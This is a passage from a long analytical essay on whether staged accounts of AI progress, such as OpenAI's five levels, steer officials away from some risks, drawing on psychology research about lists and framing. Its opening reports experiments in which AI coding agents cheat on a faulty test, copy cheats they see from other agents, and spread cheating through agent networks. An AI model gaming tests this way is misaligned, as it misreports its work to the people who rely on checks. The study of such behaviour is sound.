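Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to new problems. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had first seen an empty file. A new agent working from the first agent's notes was only slightly affected.

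Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The agents that cheated 7% of the time and those that cheated 94% of the time used the same model, so any scale that rates models individually would put them at the same level. They differed in what they could see and what they were told about acceptance. The problem also doesn't seem to belong to a particular level of ability, since it appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, old and new, and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported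 the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its training may explain this, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These results are strong, but they cover a narrow situation. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. How often cheating starts by itself in real companies is unknown. Still, the results give developers a good reason to test agents in groups where they can see one another's graded work.

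A group of agents might also reach a stage that none of its members has reached. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a coordinator writes the summary, though none could do the whole job alone. If general intelligence first appears this way, tests of individual models will not detect it, and it "may lack a clear moment of arrival". The paper suggests watching for tasks that groups can routinely do and their members cannot. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, even a risk that plainly belongs to AGI would fail the third condition, because nobody could be sure that AGI had arrived.

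### A missing step and a doubtful order

Some risks have no stage simply because the people who drew up the series left one out. OpenAI's list, for example, omitted recursive self-improvement, which Parekh added. Parekh divides recursive self-improvement into three parts, much like the stages that Field and colleagues drew from their interviews. In September 2026, Parekh placed the industry in the middle part, in which AI does most of the research under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, but no measured part of the work was fully autonomous.

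If AI shortens the time needed to build better AI, every later stage comes sooner and leaves less time to prepare. Level 4 of this popular list, in which AI helps with invention, does not convey that danger. Specialists had noticed it, however. Sarma and colleagues list recursive self-improvement as a definition of AGI in its own right, and note that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for autonomous AI research. Of the five failures, this is the easiest to repair, because one can add a step to the list.

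Soon after the press reported OpenAI's levels in 2024, David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, objected that the levels are different applications or outcomes and need not come in any particular order. Many people work independently but can't solve doctoral-level problems, and people without doctorates run grocery stores and taxi companies. An AI system might therefore run an organization before it could invent anything, or invent things before it could work alone for several days. Manheim suspected that the list was mainly marketing, meant to make OpenAI's systems look predictable.

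According to Parekh, the first three levels have arrived roughly in order, so the objection matters most for the last two. If level 5 came before level 4, officials who had prepared for the levels one by one would have prepared for the wrong danger.

### Six risks on OpenAI's levels

The test can now be applied to six risks. Reasonable people could disagree about some of the placements.

| Risk | Nearest level | Does it fit? |
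|---|---|---|
| An agent damages a company's systems during a task | 3: Agents | Yes. The power to act creates the risk, and the company knows when it grants that power. |
| AI finds and exploits software flaws unaided | 3: Agents | Poorly. Earlier agents could act but lacked the skill. |
| Cheating spreads among agents | 3: Agents | Partly. It requires agents, but depends on what they see of one another's work. |
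| AI helps a novice make a biological weapon | 1 or 2: Chatbots or Reasoners | No. Neither level indicates how much the system knows about biology. |
| AI speeds up its own development | 4: Innovators | No. The danger is faster progress through all the levels. |
| People gradually lose influence over economies and states | 5: Organizations | No. Much of the loss could come before level 5. |

Only the first risk fits its level well. The next two require agents, so news that AI had reached level 3 would help an official somewhat, but it would not reveal when either danger had become serious. The last three don't really fit any level. Some risks not in the table would fit better, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, which clearly belongs at level 1. The table shows that the levels miss important risks, but not what share of all risks they miss.

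### When an omission matters

Defenders of stages can reply that every scale leaves things out. An earthquake's magnitude doesn't measure how close the nearest city is, but seismologists don't regard this as a defect, because they have another scale for how strongly the ground shakes in a given place. OpenAI likewise presented its five levels as an explanation of progress and has a separate framework for severe dangers. That framework identified the risk from Astra, so the risk's absence from the levels did little harm.

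This reply is good as long as something else covers the missing risk. An omission becomes a fault when people use the series to decide what to prepare for, the missing risk would have changed their decision, and no other rule or office deals with it. Gradual disempowerment comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It has no level, people would need to act on it well before level 5, and a threshold for one dangerous ability would not detect it.

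Some evidence suggests that people do use stages in this way. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises run in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. But the participants started with different definitions of AGI, so the effect of a definition is hard to separate from the outlook of the people who chose it.

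## Two other views: AI does not advance in stages, or stage talk is not what steers attention

Defenders and critics of stages share two assumptions, each with its own opponents. The first is that AI's growing abilities are the right thing to follow, whether or not they come in neat steps. The second is that the way officials describe those abilities affects which risks they notice.

### Looking for risk where people use AI

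Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reject the first assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

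Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from laboratory to society into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organizations, norms and laws. Each part has its own speed limit. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

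On this view, decision-makers should look for risk in deployment. One of their examples is a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool could partly rely on doctors' own judgment, a flaw that a hospital could not have learned about from any scale of AI ability.

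Kapoor and Narayanan prioritize risks such as entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and concentrated power. These resemble Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such risks threaten humanity's existence. They also blame the ordinary pursuit of profit and power more than cyberattackers.

Their 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 what AI would be like in 2026, his technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society mostly got even the direction of change wrong. The guide also says that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized.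 If this pattern is general, officials could learn little about the harms to expect even from a stage narrative that is right about every stage.

Kapoor and Narayanan sometimes describe AI progress as a series of steps themselves, but they object to a series that contains only capabilities. They describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists four stages of his own: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. A new model belongs to the first stage, and most of its effects come later.

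### The march to AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry's power, argued in 2025 that companies keep announcing that AGI is close because the promise attracts investment. Building ever-larger models takes data and computing power that a handful of companies already control, so a government that joins the race to AGI strengthens those companies. The institute also argued that the belief that somebody will build AGI anyway gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the systems people use today.

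One of its examples is a remark by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harms of data centres, arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing so. The AI Now Institute replies that this leaves out political will, international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes. It also thinks talk of AGI promotes technical experts over people who know a field from working in it, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI.

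This is good evidence about who benefits from the story, but weaker evidence that the story changed policy. The US government had other reasons to support AI companies, including rivalry with China. The institute itself describes how the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, before the term AGI was in use, because of military hopes and fear of Japanese competition. Governments seem able to neglect other priorities for the sake of advanced computing even without a story about progress toward AGI.

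Part of the institute's case has also become less convincing over time. It called the models of 2025 shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the argument about market power doesn't depend on the models being weak, and if anything it matters more when they are strong.

The AI Now Institute and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that officials should look at present uses of AI and distrust companies' forecasts. But the institute wants the people affected to have a deciding voice in whether AI is used at all, while Kapoor and Narayanan want people to get AI's benefits, which means removing some of the barriers to its spread. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticizes people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and make limits on adoption a goal in themselves.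 It doesn't name the institute, and wanting to shift power, as the institute does, is different from wanting to keep things as they are. Still, the institute and Kapoor and Narayanan would probably disagree about whether nurses should be able to veto a useful diagnostic tool.

### Does fast progress refute them?

AI may be moving too fast for the comparison with electricity to hold. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, as saying that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should work for anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly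 Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people need not prepare for risks that are still some way off.

The 2025 guide answers that a breakthrough should not count against the theory, which predicts slow effects even when capabilities advance rapidly. That answer is consistent, but it means that only effects outside the laboratory can test the theory. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world much faster than electricity did. The Riemann proof makes the first two more plausible. It is much weaker evidence for the third, and Kapoor and Narayanan's view of economic change depends mostly on whether the third is true.

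They have also adjusted their position. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

In September, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's chart of how far it had automated its own research. He expected no "phase change" even if AI did nearly all the tasks. Many software teams already had AI write almost all their code, yet they still needed engineers and released products only moderately faster. The work left to people was hard to specify as a task. But he made an exception for fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, because people could lose control of the process. He called this a better target for regulation than thresholds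 for computing power, superintelligence or harm.

That exception is considerable because it gives officials a step in AI's abilities to watch for, and they would have to watch for it inside laboratories, before any product reached the public. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organization that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. A proof that a computer can verify is easy to check, so they can accept the Riemann result without changing their minds about open-ended tasks.

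Their theory holds up better for jobs than for attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May 2026, an attacker need not wait for an organization to adopt AI. They propose building resilience, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix security flaws, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that temporary limits on access might give defenders a few months to prepare. But to use those months, someone has to know that a dangerous ability has arrived, so looking only at deployment would be a mistake. The guide itself calls capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for large effects and describes plans for an early warning system based on them.

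### Money, politics and what people can measure

There is a simpler objection to the other assumption, that descriptions affect attention. Decision-makers may overlook risks because noticing them would be against their interests, and then choose vocabulary that fits.

Suppose a company runs a popular companion chatbot and suspects that the chatbot makes some users dangerously dependent. The suspicion has a 30% chance of being right, and a $1 million study would settle the question. If the study confirmed the harm, the company would have to fix the product and lose $40 million. If the harm is real and nobody confirms it, the harm costs society $60 million, of which the company pays only $5 million in complaints and lawsuits.

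The study would cost the company an expected $13 million (the $1 million plus 30% of $40 million), while skipping it would cost $1.5 million. For society as a whole, skipping it would cost $18 million, so the study is worth doing. But the company has a good financial reason not to do it, and the figures are the same whether it calls the chatbot a tool, a colleague or an intelligence. Competition adds to that reason, because a company that fixes its product may lose users to a rival that never checked.

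These numbers are invented, but governments' behavior offers some real evidence. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2026, it said that governments had not acted as AI crossed thresholds. Officials had the kind of signal that defenders of stages recommend, and it was not enough to make them act. Anthropic was explaining why it had loosened its own commitments, so it had some reason to emphasize government inaction. Officials may also have noticed the risks and decided to do nothing, since the remark is about action rather than attention.

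Kapoor and Narayanan argue that action on resilience is slow because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and decades of added procedures and veto points have made these harder for the US government to achieve. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier, since the president can act alone. Officials may therefore pay more attention to risks that have a convenient remedy. People with opposite expectations about AI had also agreed on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet by May 2026 none of this had led to concrete federal action. Disagreement over how to describe AI progress can hardly explain why measures that both sides wanted were neglected.

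What people can measure also steers their attention. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they overrepresent harms that make news. There is very little research on how criminals use AI.

Commercial interests may even influence the vocabulary people use to describe AI progress. Ilya Sutskever promoted scaling models while at OpenAI, which needed to raise funds for it. Later, as head of a start-up with much less capital, he said that the data for such training was running out. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that commercial interest explains the change, though Sutskever may have changed his view because of something he learned.

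The incentives explanation works best for a company that suspects a harm and prefers not to confirm it. It works less well for academics and officials who would gain from finding a new danger but sometimes miss it anyway. It also doesn't explain why people want what they want. A minister who thinks national greatness depends on AI has different incentives from one who doesn't.

### Shared pictures of the future

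Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls such wants sociotechnical imaginaries, which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. Members of a group share an imaginary and repeat it in speeches and plans. It becomes stable once institutions build it into budgets, agencies and laws. It can then affect which projects get money and which worries seem reasonable, even if nobody mentions it.

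This is the main rival to the explanation from incentives, because it puts the narrative before the incentive. If a government pictures AI leadership as the route to prosperity, it funds AI companies, which then have an incentive to promise leadership. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study describes a lock-in, in which promises create pressure to invest and investments create pressure to deliver.

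Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the idea to AI risk by comparing three texts:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and calls for an international "off switch".
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, treats technology and free markets as the source of nearly everything good.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts marginalized communities first and counts refusing to build a system as a legitimate choice.

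They examined what each text says about the future, who matters, the role of science and how much people can still change. They found that all three present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the text's own remedy. They find similar thinking in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order treated danger as a matter of scale by setting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, though a "low-risk" system may do harm in a setting nobody foresaw.

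Three manifestos are a small sample, and manifestos nearly always say that everything depends on acting now. DAIR's text is also hard to call deterministic, since it says that people can reshape or reject AI. Nobody desires the future MIRI describes, so it fits Jasanoff's definition awkwardly. Incentives can also explain the policies. Officials may have chosen computing power as a threshold mainly because it is easy to count.

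Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. Without that evidence, their paper shows that manifestos and laws resemble each other, but not that one produced the other. A better test would be a case in which the shared picture of AI changed while the money and politics stayed much the same. American policy after 2023 doesn't meet that condition, because the administration changed too.

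### Where the four views disagree

The four views are that stages help officials, that stages hide risks, that AI's capabilities are the wrong thing to put in a series, and that incentives matter more than descriptions. They differ on five questions.

| Question | Stages help | Stages hide risks | Wrong series | Incentives decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do lists of categories hide what they omit? | A little, but having no list is worse | Yes | Yes, if they list only capabilities | Mainly when remembering is costly |
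| Do stories about AI change people's judgement of risk? | Yes, and they can prompt early preparation | Yes, and they crowd out other risks | Yes, often to the benefit of AI companies | Not much once money is at stake |
| Did staged accounts of earlier technologies mislead people? | Less than they helped | Yes, about dangers outside the stages | Yes, especially about the speed of change | People would have missed the same harms anyway |
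| Do capability thresholds miss real harms? | Some, which other rules can cover | Yes, especially gradual ones | Yes, most harms that depend on use | Yes, those that companies would rather not track |
| Does anything work better? | More precise scales | Profiles of uneven abilities and measures of gradual harm | Monitoring of use, and resilience | Duties to measure harm and pay for it |

The question of whether categories hide risks is older than the current stage narratives. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence, for example, without anyone misusing it or any system failing. The division is therefore incomplete, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people who use it think less about deterrence.

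Jasanoff's theory complicates the second question. If shared pictures of the future work through budgets and institutions built up over years, changing a few words in a text that someone reads for ten minutes may have little effect, even if the theory is right.

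## Do people overlook risks that a list of categories leaves out?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people overlook what a list leaves out, in experiments about broken-down cars, stock markets and lung scans rather than AI. In most of them, researchers give similar groups of people different lists, or the same list divided differently, and compare their answers. This design can show that a list caused people to overlook something, which critics of stage narratives need to establish.

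### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use them to estimate how safe a complex system is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) drew one for a car that won't start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw the whole tree, while others saw a shorter one without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism. Both groups estimated how often each branch they saw would be the cause.

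| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

On the shortened tree, a faulty ignition counts as an "other" problem. The share for "all other problems" should therefore have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, because the three missing branches had accounted for 39 percentage points. People gave it only 14%, an increase of about 6 points. They assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

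The share for "other" nearly doubled, so people seemed to realise that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. An official could likewise agree that a list of AI risks is incomplete and still prepare far too little for the risks it leaves out.

Experienced mechanics did better, but when they saw a shortened tree, the share they assigned to "other" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about a subject were likewise more accurate but still adjusted too little for the missing branches. Most legislators' knowledge of AI is closer to the ordinary drivers' knowledge of cars than to the mechanics'.

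Participants in the car experiment had nothing to lose by remembering the ignition system. This counts against the view that people overlook risks mainly when noticing them would be against their interests. Incentives may matter more in a company or a ministry, but people can miss a great deal even without an incentive to overlook it.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree's branches made little difference to people's estimates, but splitting one branch into two made people judge the two together as more important than the original branch. Later researchers disagreed about why.

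### Why naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

One explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned this idea into a formula:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B, and s(A), the support for A, is how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging it. In the theory, support also tends to grow when someone "unpacks" a description into its parts. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), and often less.

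Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official has a list of three AI dangers and is judging whether the next serious incident will be one of them or something else. The listed dangers have a support of 8 and "something else" has a support of 2, so the official gives "something else" a probability of 2/10, or 20%. A colleague then unpacks "something else" into theft of a model, a fault in the training data, and anything else, with supports of 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The probability rises to 4/12, or 33%, although the official has no new evidence.

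Unpacking the listed dangers has the opposite effect. If a more detailed description raised their support from 8 to 12 while support for "something else", not unpacked, stayed at 2, the probability of "something else" would fall to 2/14, or about 14%. So a detailed account of the dangers at each stage of AI progress might make dangers outside the stages seem less likely, even if it never mentions them.

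Tversky and Koehler gave two reasons for the effect. Unpacking can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it can make the ones they remembered stand out more. They also found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. The mechanics were judging frequencies, since they estimated how many of 100 breakdowns each branch would cause, but they still put too few under "other".

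The formula is probably too simple, because it implies that the judged probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to exactly 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the total can be higher or lower, and proposed an extension of the theory to allow for this.

A different experiment raises doubts about whether unpacking a category makes it seem more likely. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes asking people how likely it was that a business school other than Wharton would next top a magazine's ranking. Spelling this out as Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school did not raise the probability they gave. The total did go up when each of these options was listed separately and judged on its own. The names may have added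 nothing in the first case because people had already thought of schools such as Harvard. But the result suggests that giving a risk its own line in a list may raise its judged probability more than mentioning it under another heading.

### The pull towards equal shares

The business-school question comes from Fox and Clemen (2005), who offer another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They think people typically start by giving every category on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know about each one. People's answers therefore depend on how the possibilities were divided up, an effect called partition dependence.

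A simple formula shows how this could work:

judged share = w(k/n) + (1 − w)p

The list has *n* categories, and *k* of them cover the risk in question. The considered share, *p*, is the share the person would give the risk after thinking about it without a list. The weight *w* runs from 0, for someone the list does not influence, to 1, for someone who gives every category an equal share.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and an official thinks, on reflection, that 40% of the danger from AI lies outside three named categories, so *p* is 0.40. If "other" is the fourth category, its judged share is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.325. If three named categories replace "other", making six in all, the same risks get 0.5 × 3/6 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.45. The share has risen by more than a third, though the official's considered view hasn't changed. It is now above 0.40, so dividing a list more finely can make people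 overestimate a risk as well as keep them from overlooking it.

Fox and Clemen found shifts of this kind even among people with relevant training. They asked MBA students who had studied probability where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. They also asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study such judgements professionally, how many members the society would have in five years. In each case, some people saw the outcome as one category and others saw it divided into several. The figures in the last column below are only rough, because they come from applying the formula to the median answers.

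| Outcome | As one category | Divided into several | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |

The median student rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and the median answers matched equal shares exactly. The students knew more about the NASDAQ, with a median rating of 7, and the list influenced them less. It influenced the decision analysts least, but their estimate still more than doubled when the list changed.

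Lists can also affect how people set priorities and divide money, which is closer to what officials do. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a study in which business students gave weights to the things that mattered in a future job. "Job security" received a weight of 0.30 as a single item. When the researchers split it into the stability of the firm and the security of the person's own job, the two parts together received 0.44. In another study, executive MBA students divided a company's capital. The median share for the same American health-care business was 33% when it was listed as one of three divisions and 20% when it was listed as one of six subdivisions.

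### What explains the car experiment?

The pull towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment. "All other problems" and the three omitted branches made up four of the seven categories on the full tree, so equal shares would have given them 57%. On the shortened tree, "all other problems" was one of four categories, so its equal share would have been 25%. The pull could therefore produce a difference of at most 32 percentage points, and only if people had no views of their own about cars. They did have views, since they thought a weak battery was about five times as likely as vandalism, yet the actual difference was about 33 points.

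Something else must have contributed. The simplest explanation is that people didn't think of causes that weren't listed. Some categories may also have been ambiguous, so someone who no longer saw a branch for the starting system might have counted its faults under the battery. Or people may have assumed that the researchers had listed all the important causes. Fox and Clemen tested all three and concluded that these explanations could not fully account for partition dependence. Each could still partly explain why people underestimated "other" in 1978.

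The possibility that people trusted the list to be complete matters most for AI. In a laboratory, it would make the result less interesting, because people would only be guessing what the researchers wanted. But an official who receives a list of stages from a leading AI company may well assume, reasonably, that the company has included whatever matters. The official would then overlook the omitted risks, just as if they had forgotten them.

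### How well the results hold up

Even the wording of a question can suggest a way of dividing up the possibilities. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording brings to mind two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't, and the median answer was 30%. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings to mind seven possibilities, and the median answer was 15%.

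Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies under a plan registered in advance, with 603 Americans, several times as many people as in any of the originals. For the hottest day, the median answers were about 24% and 15%, a smaller difference than in the original but in the same direction. Two other questions, whether the warmest day would be a weekday and whether a job applicant would receive an offer, also produced clear differences. A question about a women's lacrosse league produced a weak result that only one of two statistical tests supported. A question about whether IBM's share price would rise more than any other in a group of 30 showed no reliable difference.

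The result of the study that asked people to make a choice did not replicate. In the replication, people could take $10 for certain or bet on IBM's shares for a chance of $50, and 21% bet when the wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 24% when it suggested 30. In the original study, which used General Motors, the figures were 23% and 11%. This weakens the case for applying the research to decisions, since a list that changes officials' estimates may not change what they do. The comparison isn't perfect, because some participants in the original study received real money according to their choices and nobody in the replication did.

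Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, records it as mixed. Both descriptions seem fair. In a related experiment, people spread their choice of sweets across whichever bowls the sweets came in. One attempt to repeat it failed and another succeeded. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two further studies in which the way the possibilities were divided still influenced people's answers when they could give a range instead of a single figure.

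Changing a few words is much subtler than removing three branches from a tree, so the weak results for wording are only indirect evidence about omissions. Studies found the effect of omissions in both laypeople and specialists, and the shift in the car experiment was very large.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

The experiments so far concern how people weigh possibilities. People can also fail to see something in front of them because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* summarizes the best-known medical example, a 2013 study by Drew, Vo and Wolfe. They gave 24 experienced radiologists five sets of lung scans and asked them to find nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. In the last set, a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images.

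Twenty of the radiologists didn't report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Expertise seems to have helped slightly, since *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices who did the same task saw it. In that paper's own experiment, though, professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, probably because they were better at ignoring what didn't matter to the comparison.

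The radiologists who missed the gorilla in a lung scan arguably still did their job, since a gorilla has no medical meaning. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found only five papers that had studied the problem in radiology, but some of them used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. According to the review, radiologists also miss things for other reasons. For instance, finding one abnormality can make them less likely to find the next. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reports that radiologists learn in training to detect problems other than the one they are looking for, and that they may have search strategies for doing so.

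The result applies only partly to policy. A radiologist studies a scan alone and in minutes, whereas a government may consider a risk for years while journalists, researchers and opposing parties point out what it has missed. Policy risks can also rarely be seen directly, as the gorilla could, so someone usually has to argue that they exist. The closest parallel is probably a tester who checks an AI model for a fixed set of dangerous abilities. The tester has a defined target and a deadline, and may see strange behaviour in a transcript but not record it because the test is for something else. Even then, the study cannot show how many radiologists would have noticed the gorilla without a target, because all of them were looking for nodules.

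### From lists of faults to stages of AI

None of these studies tested AI stages. A fault tree lists things that can go wrong, whereas OpenAI's five levels list things AI might be able to do. Someone reading the levels has to work out the dangers first, and the levels have no "other" category to remind them that the list may be incomplete. People also don't normally ask officials to give each stage a percentage.

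These differences make the size of any effect hard to predict. It could be smaller than in the car experiment, because officials have advisers and time, and a single reminder might be enough to make them consider a missing risk. It could also be larger, because most adults know that cars have ignition systems but far fewer have heard of gradual disempowerment, and people leaned most towards equal shares when they knew least.

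The experiments are easier to apply to a list that pairs stages with risks. Morris and colleagues match levels of autonomy to 12 example risks in a table, where three entries concern economic disruption and one concerns misalignment. A reader who gave every entry equal attention would give economic disruption three times as much as misalignment. They would give none to cheating that spreads from one AI agent to another, which is not in the table.

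The car experiment compared a long list with a short one, and people did better with the long one. It doesn't show that they would do better with no list.

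## Do stories about AI change which risks people worry about?

A stage narrative is a story as well as a list, so it might steer people's attention even if it leaves nothing out. Framing researchers distinguish two ways this could happen.

One way a story could affect how people judge risks is by describing the same facts in different words. In a well-known 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and only 22% chose it. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome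 as losing 400, so the wording must have made the difference.

The other way is to stress different facts, as a stage narrative does. Someone told that AI is moving from chatbots to agents learns something different from someone told how many copies of a system are running. If they then worry about different risks, both may be reasoning well from what they heard. But an official who responds sensibly to a partial account can still prepare for the wrong risk.

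### Crime as a beast or a virus

Some words fall between these two kinds of framing. Calling AI a "colleague" gives no definite information about what it can do, but it invites a comparison with people. The best-known experiments on such comparisons are about crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. Only 3% of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them.

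Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what people notice. In it, 178 people read reports that differed by a single word, then chose one of four subjects to investigate: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. In the "beast" group 40% chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% in the "virus" group. Everyone could see all four subjects, so the metaphor seems to have changed what people wanted to find out rather than what they remembered. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor to the end of the report, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the metaphor influences how people read what follows. If so, a stage narrative would matter most at the start of a briefing.

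The same researchers reported a similar effect on people's choices from a list of policies in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) and did not find the effect. They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". They scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of the person's two preferred policies involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

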